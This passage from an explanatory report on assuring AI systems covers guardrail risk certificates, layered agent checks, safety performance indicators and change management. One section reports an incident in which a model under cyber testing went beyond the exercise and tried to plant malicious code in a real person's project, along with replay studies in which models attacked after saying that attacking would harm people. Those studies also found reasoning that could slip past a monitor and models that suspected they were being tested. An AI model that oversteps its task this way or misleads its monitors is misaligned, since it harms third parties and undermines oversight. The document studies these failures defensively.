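1. The main model writes until it completes a claim, which is roughly a sentence.
2. The guardrail model scores the text so far.
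3. If the text looks too risky, the software deletes the latest claim and the main model writes another.
4. If the main model gets stuck, the software disturbs its internal state so that the next attempt is different.

Kang and colleagues define the risk of an answer *y* to a prompt *x* as

*R*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − *G*("safe" | *x*, *y*),

where *G* is the probability that the guardrail model gives to the label "safe". They run the system on *N* calibration prompts and calculate the average risk *a*. The certificate is an upper limit *b* on the true average risk, and it holds with a probability of at least 1 − *δ* if future prompts come from the same source as the calibration prompts. They calculate two limits and use the smaller. One of them is the value of *b* above *a* that solves

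*a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)) = ln(1/*δ*)/*N*.

If every calibration answer has a risk of zero, this simplifies to *b* = 1 − *δ*<sup>1/*N*</sup>. For 299 prompts and 95% confidence, the limit is 1%, the same as when the chatbot's classifier makes no errors in its test.

The two results mean different things. Clinicians labelled the emergencies in the classifier's test, but here an answer's risk comes from the guardrail model's score. If the model gives the caffeine leaflet a 0.998 probability of being safe, the certificate uses a risk of 0.002, whether or not the leaflet harms the user.

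Filtering makes this worse, because the only answers that get through are those the guardrail model has classified as safe. Suppose a tenth of the main model's drafts are harmful, and the guardrail model rejects 90% of these and no harmless ones. After filtering, about 1.1% of the answers are harmful. If the guardrail model gives only yes-or-no verdicts, it classifies all the remaining answers as safe, so the measured risk is zero.

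In tests with two public sets of harmful requests, every configuration that Kang and colleagues certified stayed below their chosen risk of 0.10. But guardrail models also measured the risk in these tests, so the results do not show how often people would have judged the answers harmful. The method took about seven seconds per answer, or under five with some results stored for reuse. Generating ten answers and choosing the safest took more than 40 seconds.

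A safety argument could use the certificate if it added a separate claim about how often the guardrail model rates a harmful answer as safe. Clinicians would have to label a sample of the answers that got through. They could also supply the risk scores themselves. The same formula would then limit the harm that clinicians recognise, but each example would cost much more.

### Three layers for agents

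Some facts that determine whether an agent's action is safe do not exist yet when the agent plans it. In their 2026 proposal, Bensalem and colleagues therefore divide the checks on their care robot according to when the necessary information becomes available.

| Layer | When it checks | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Whether the plan matches the request, the rules and the person's authority | Rejects a plan to enter a room during rest hours |
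| Operational | After the sensors report, but before the robot moves | Whether the robot is certified for these conditions, and how much freedom it should have | Limits the speed in a dim corridor |
| Functional | While the robot moves | Whether each movement is safe | Holds the robot when a resident enters the corridor |

Information also travels back up. If someone has rearranged the furniture in a room, the functional layer reports the problem and the robot revises its plan.

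Bensalem and colleagues argue that three layers are structurally necessary. A check made before the sensors report cannot establish that a corridor is clear, and training or prompting cannot change that. They conclude that a design with fewer than three independently certified stages must either leave one kind of safety uncertified or rebuild the three stages inside a single component.

That last alternative weakens the claim considerably, because a single program that checks the plan, the surroundings and the movements in turn would satisfy it. The argument therefore establishes when to check rather than how many components to build. Separate components still have the practical advantage of being easier to certify. The argument also fits robots best. An agent that only sends emails has no movements to control, so it is less clear what its functional layer would do.

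The split between classifier and rules still applies within each layer. Bensalem and colleagues recommend that each layer combine a neural part, which handles perception and language, with a symbolic part that people can check formally. A team would therefore have to write contracts between the two parts of each layer as well as between the layers.

The proposal is a position paper with illustrative numbers, and three large problems remain open:

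- **Estimating the probabilities.** Besides the problem of dependent steps mentioned earlier, each layer adds its own uncertainty to the estimate for the whole system. If the same language model serves several layers, one weakness can affect them all.
- **Coping with change.** Bensalem and colleagues want contracts whose guarantees weaken in proportion to the violation of an assumption, instead of lapsing completely. This requires a way to measure the distance between two behaviours, which engineers have for speeds and positions but not for the meaning of sentences.
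- **Several agents.** The user layer checks a request from one person, but nothing certifies the messages that agents send each other. Bensalem and colleagues suggest another layer that traces each instruction back to a verified human.

They also accept that their design says nothing about usefulness, since a layer that blocked every action would pass.

### When a model's answers and actions disagree

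A trained refusal protects people only if the model acts on the hazards it can detect. In July 2026, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on cybersecurity exercises, the model went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. The test allowed internet access, and the cyber safeguards used with Anthropic's general-release models were off. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the attack caused no real-world harm.

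Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, software replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers added evidence to this summary that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the task.

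With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With sixteen edits, it still attacked in every run when it continued the task. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between the models' answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models.

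ChatGPT Health showed a similar gap when it described a warning sign of severe asthma and still recommended waiting. One remedy would be to ask the model separately whether an action is harmful and have a fixed rule block the action if the answer is yes. The replays suggest this would help only sometimes. Without the added evidence, Mythos 5 usually did not classify the attack as both harmful and out of scope even when asked, so the rule would probably not have blocked the original attack.

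The model's explanations could also mislead a guard. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid justifications the researchers found were for concluding that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning" and note that it would probably have kept Anthropic's monitor from flagging the model's behaviour in another incident. A guard should therefore judge the proposed action against facts it obtains independently, and give little weight to the agent's reasons.

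A conventional control, such as running the exercise on a network with no route to the internet, would have prevented the attack from reaching anyone, without any judgement about the maintainer. UK AISI now says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected, and it no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

### Training or external guards

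Bloomfield and Rushby argue for external guards on the grounds of independence. Guardrails trained into a model, like the guard in Architecture 3, are not independent because they use the same picture of the situation as the system they check. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that internal guardrails can be beneficial, but hold that this benefit "cannot be assured". In 2025 they also considered AI a long way from real intelligence. That view is now outdated, but the argument from independence does not depend on it, since Mythos 5 attacked even though it was capable enough to recognise the harm when asked.

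Unlike a guard, training protects users of every application built on the model, including those whose developers add no guard, and does not require a second model to read each message. OpenAI reports that teaching its models the safety policies directly and having them reason about those policies significantly improved on its earlier training methods. An external guard that is itself a language model can share the main model's mistakes.

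In their larger experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The results might seem to show that training is solving the problem.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason the model gave when it did not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
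| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 did much better, but they suspected far more often that they were taking an alignment test. The researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement would remain in situations the models took to be real. GPT-5.5's perfect score is weak evidence of good training, because it mostly stopped when an attack looked impractical. GPT-6 Astra's result may make its training look worse than it is, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it received were fabricated.

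Developers should both train the model to avoid dangerous outputs and add external controls, but an assurance case should rely mostly on the external controls. Training makes dangerous outputs rarer, so an external guard has to act less often. The operator can keep the guard at a fixed version, test it on the operator's own cases and review its decisions in a log. If the guard is another language model, these tests support only a modest claim, such as a miss rate of 1%. Stronger claims need controls that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as withholding passwords for systems outside an agent's task.

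Operators can add such guards only if the model's supplier lets them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers of general-purpose models provide "hooks", points where an application can send a draft or proposed action to an outside check before it takes effect. If an agent carries out its actions on the supplier's servers without hooks, the operator has to rely on the supplier's training and safeguards or restrict what the agent can access.

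## Keeping the argument valid in service and after changes

The chatbot's assurance case relies on tests of one version of the classifier on messages from one group of people. Six months after launch, teenagers may have a new word for an overdose, or the team that takes transfers may no longer have a night shift. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, warns that a claim about a system in service can become invalid without an obvious failure. The operator therefore has to decide before release what to measure while the chatbot runs, and how much of the case to redo when someone changes the chatbot.

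### Safety performance indicators

A safety performance indicator (SPI) is a measurement with a threshold, attached to one claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim has failed. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, use this definition to exclude many common metrics. User satisfaction with the chatbot is not an SPI, because no safety claim depends on it. A measured miss rate isn't one either until someone sets the maximum rate the safety case allows.

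A guard acts on one message at a time, but many indicators can be interpreted only with data from the whole service. In Koopman and Kane's example, a safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. A single incident may be the one allowed, so engineers have to check the whole fleet's record. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a car that should stay at least a metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or its safety case may be deficient.

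*Lagging* indicators count harm that has already happened, such as collisions. *Leading* indicators count events that tend to come before harm, such as a sensor's failures to detect pedestrians. The chatbot's eight main claims could have these indicators, whose thresholds are invented.

| Claim | Indicator | The claim fails at | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is complete | Harmful conversations that fit no listed hazard | One | Lagging |
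| Outputs that meet their requirements keep the risk acceptable | Users harmed although every output met its requirements | Two in a year | Lagging |
| The classifier meets its contract | Emergencies found in a weekly sample of 3,000 messages that scored below the emergency threshold | Two in four weeks | Leading |
| The rules permit only outputs that meet the requirements | Replies in a weekly sample that a pharmacist rejects although the class was right | One | Leading |
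| The classifier's guarantees cover what the rules assume | Reports used outside the contract, for example with an emergency threshold above 0.01 | One | Leading |
| No text bypasses the rules | Messages to users with no matching entry in the guard's log | One | Leading |
| The emergency message and the transfer are safe | Failed daily test calls to the numbers in the message | One | Leading |
| Components, staff and users do not interact in a hazardous way | Transfers that wait more than five minutes | 1% in a day | Leading |

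The safety standard UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). It covers autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, and its third edition added self-driving trucks (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) lists the relevant clauses. One note rules out relying on lagging indicators alone. An operator who counted only harmed users would learn that the classifier was failing only after people had been hurt. Developers must also record which version of the system each measurement came from and, before a software update, consider whether the indicators need updating too.

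Even a leading indicator can miss a serious change. A clinician who spends 30 seconds on each message needs 25 hours a week to read 3,000. Suppose the chatbot receives 100,000 messages a week, including 200 emergencies, and the classifier just meets its contract by missing two of them. The clinician will then find two or more misses, enough to cross the indicator's threshold, in only about 3% of four-week periods, so false alarms are rare. The indicator will cross its threshold in about 96% of periods if the miss rate rises to 20%, but in only about 9% if the rate doubles to 2%.

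An indicator that hasn't crossed its threshold is therefore weak evidence that its claim is true. Ratiu and colleagues make the same point in general, and add that a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an indicator. They suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If someone is harmed before any leading indicator crosses its threshold, the team needs better indicators.

### Withdrawing permission when evidence lapses

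When an indicator crosses its threshold, engineers can correct the safety case, repair the system or restrict its use. The restrictions that Ratiu and colleagues describe for vehicles range from lower speeds to grounding the fleet. The chatbot's rule owners could agree on restrictions before release. For example, if the classifier's indicator crosses its threshold, the chatbot could stop sending leaflets and free text until the classifier passes a new test.

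Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes software that imposes such restrictions automatically. Shajari distinguishes *valid* evidence from evidence that is *applicable* to present conditions. Suppose engineers tested a trading agent in calm markets, and then prices collapse. The test results are still valid, but they no longer justify letting the agent trade unsupervised. The software might lower the agent's trading limits, require human approval for each trade or allow the agent only to make recommendations. New evidence can restore the agent's permissions, up to a ceiling set by the person who authorised it.

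The software gives each new set of permissions a version number. If it approves an order under version 41 and the agent's permissions shrink before the order leaves the queue, the version becomes 42 and a gateway rejects the order. The chatbot needs the same protection, so that a leaflet approved just before a restriction doesn't reach the user once the restriction is in force.

Shajari tested a prototype on trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The tests show that the prototype followed its design in one domain, but not that it prevents harm. The prototype also cannot respond to an undetected change, such as a new slang word for an overdose. Restrictions on the chatbot could be automatic, but a person should approve lifting them, because an indicator that detects no change is weak evidence that nothing has changed.

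### Four changes and the evidence they affect

After a change, engineers carry out a *change-impact analysis*, tracing the links from the changed part to every claim that depends on it. Redoing the whole safety case would be safest, but it would take so long that the operator might put off useful repairs. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends writing down in advance when and how to do this analysis. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes that software rerun the formal checks that need little computation and that people review the high-stakes claims. Automated analysis can also raise false alarms. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes one method that relies on people to remove them.

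| Change | What the team must redo | What usually still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained classifier | Miss rates, false restrictions, calibration, robustness and overlap with other checks | Checks on the rule table |
| Changed rule | Checks on the table, the pharmacist's review and the decision that the classifier is accurate enough | The classifier's measured error rates at the same thresholds |
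| New hazard class | Labels, training, error rates, thresholds, the rule table and the contract | The check that nothing bypasses the rules |
| New user population | Hazard list, error rates, calibration, leaflets, emergency numbers and staffing | The check that the code follows the rule table |

Testing a retrained classifier requires finding 299 emergencies, which takes about 1,250 hours of reading. Monthly versions would need 15,000 hours a year, or more than eight full-time clinicians. Lee and colleagues include a less laborious type of argument, which compares a new version with the previous one. Clinicians could run both on the same messages and read every emergency that only the new version missed. But small losses can accumulate. If each of twelve versions misses 10% more emergencies than the one before, a miss rate of 1% grows to 3.1%. The comparison can therefore find new faults,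 but it cannot replace the full test against the contract.

**A new hazard class** can affect the existing classes too. Suppose the operator adds one for eating disorders, so that the system can respond properly to "how few calories can I live on?" Clinicians have to relabel old messages, because some general questions now belong in the new class. Until now, a more severe class never permitted an output that a less severe one forbade, but the new class breaks this ordering. It might permit free text without calorie figures but no leaflets about laxatives, whereas a medication question permits leaflets but no free text. Mistaking either class for the other can then permit a forbidden output, so the contract needs a limit on each mistake.

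**A new user population** can make the scores wrong even if the classifier is as good as ever at telling emergencies from other messages. Suppose a heart clinic offers the chatbot to its patients, and 2% of their messages are emergencies, compared with 0.2% before. If emergencies and harmless messages each look the same as they used to, the odds of an emergency at any given score are higher by a factor of

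(0.02/0.98) / (0.002/0.998) ≈ 10.2.

A score of 0.008 now corresponds to a probability of about 0.076, above the rule owners' threshold of 0.01. They could lower the threshold on the reported score to about 0.001, but this would increase false restrictions, and the staff would receive about ten times as many real emergencies.

**A changed rule** can invalidate evidence about an unchanged classifier. Suppose the rule owners decide that the chatbot should send an ambulance whenever the class is "emergency or self-harm". Only about 2,200 of the 100,000 weekly messages receive that class, but about 2,000 of those are false restrictions. These were acceptable in the safety case when each led to an unneeded message, but now each would send an unneeded ambulance. The classifier would still meet its contract, but that would no longer be enough to support the claim that the risk is acceptable.

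Raising the threshold would create another gap. If an unneeded ambulance is a ninth as bad as a missed emergency, the threshold should be 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. But the contract guarantees a 1% miss rate only for thresholds up to 0.01, and the team checked calibration only near 0.008. A better design would keep 0.01 for the emergency message and set a higher threshold for the ambulance, with its own calibration test. The operator would also have to check whether users who fear an unwanted ambulance describe their symptoms less openly.

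The same problem arises when a regulator changes the acceptable failure rate. Levy and Perl stress that passing their statistical test is meaningful only for the stated failure limit and range of conditions. If the limit for missed emergencies fell from 1% to 0.1%, the chatbot's perfect result on 299 emergencies would remain correct, but the team would need a perfect result on 2,995 to support the new limit.

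### Replacing a component that meets the same contract

The proof about the rules still holds after a change of classifier if the new one meets the same contract, so in principle the team need not re-examine the rest of the system. But the proof covers only the properties in the contract, and the rest of the system may depend on other properties of the classifier.

The old component may have been better than its contract required. Suppose the old classifier falsely restricted 0.5% of harmless messages, and the new one restricts 2%, the most the contract allows. Transfers rise from about 700 a week to almost 2,200, which is too many for three people on duty to handle. Both classifiers meet the contract, but the staffing was sufficient only because the old one performed better than required.

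The new component may also fail on different cases. Suppose the chatbot asks users whether they have taken more than the label says, and the old and new classifiers each miss 20 of 2,000 emergencies. If most of the old classifier's misses were overdoses, the question might have caught 15 of them and left five. If the new classifier mostly misses chest pain, the question might catch only two and leave 18. The number of emergencies missed by both checks would then more than triple, although the classifier's miss rate is the same.

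Other failures come from things the contract doesn't mention. A new classifier might slow down the software that sends the emergency message, or share an underlying model with the chatbot's other guard. A classifier built on a language model might follow instructions in the message it is supposed to classify, a hazard the old classifier may not have had. The surroundings may also have changed since the team wrote the contract. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends treating contracts as versioned documents that change with the model, its training data and its operating conditions.

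Meeting the same contract therefore reduces the work, but the whole system still needs testing. The operator could run the new classifier on live messages for a few weeks without letting it affect replies. This would show the extra transfers before release, and clinicians could read the messages on which the two classifiers disagree.

### Rare faults and repair by experience

Monitoring also lets engineers fix the failures they find. How much this helps depends on how the faults are distributed. Koopman's two systems both fail about once in a million uses. One has 100 serious faults, each appearing once in 100 million uses, and the other has 100,000, each appearing once in 100 billion.

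A fault that appears with probability *q* per use stays hidden through *N* uses with a probability of

(1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup> ≈ e<sup>−*qN*</sup>.

The table shows what happens if engineers immediately and perfectly repair each fault they see.

| | 100 faults | 100,000 faults |
|---|---|---|
| Share of faults seen in a billion uses | 99.995% | 0.995% |
| Average uses per failure after those repairs | About 22 billion | About 1.01 million |
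| Faults repaired in the first 69 million uses | 50 | 69 |
| Fall in the failure rate after those 69 million uses | 50% | 0.07% |
| Uses needed to halve the failure rate | 69 million | 69 billion |

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman (2018) gives the same figure, 1.01 million, but in miles, and concludes that the repairs bring no real improvement. A long list of repairs is therefore poor evidence of safety. After 69 million uses, the engineers with 100,000 faults have repaired more than the engineers with 100, but their system is hardly any safer. A failure rate that falls as repairs accumulate is better evidence. At 100,000 messages a week, the chatbot would need about 190 years to reach a billion uses.

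The example assumes that each repair removes only one fault, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose the 100,000 faults form 1,000 families of 100, and one repair fixes a whole family, as new training data about slang might. After a billion uses, the engineers would have seen about 63% of the families, and the system would fail once in 2.7 million uses. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) expects that generalising from observed events to classes of unusual situations will help, but cautions that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing might still not work if there are enough rare surprises.

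Repairs can also achieve less than the example assumes. Koopman warns in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining may not fix even a known fault, and cites a report that a school district tried and failed to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. Waymo had updated its software on November 17, 2025, after robotaxis slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove on. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation.

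On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The NTSB's March account is preliminary and does not name a probable cause, but it shows that a hazard can return through a remote assistant's mistake, which a software repair may not prevent. An indicator that counts every time a car passes a stopped school bus would include this incident, but one that counts only driving-software errors might miss it.

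Repairing faults found in service works better when a system starts with few of them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults greatly improves long-run safety, even if the fleet keeps operating and some repairs are imperfect. They also describe *bootstrapping*, which extends a safety claim in stages. Given strong prior confidence in the design, 10,000 failure-free hours of testing can support a claim about the 100,000 hours that the first few systems will run in their first year. That year's experience then supports a claim about the next, larger fleet. Early users bear more risk, but the estimated risk must be acceptable from the start.

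Koopman accepts bootstrapping only when it begins with justified confidence in the design, which engineers can't yet have in a learned classifier. Bootstrapping also assumes the future will resemble the past, and a software update can break that assumption. If the operator retrains the chatbot's classifier after two years of good service, those years are evidence mainly about the old version.
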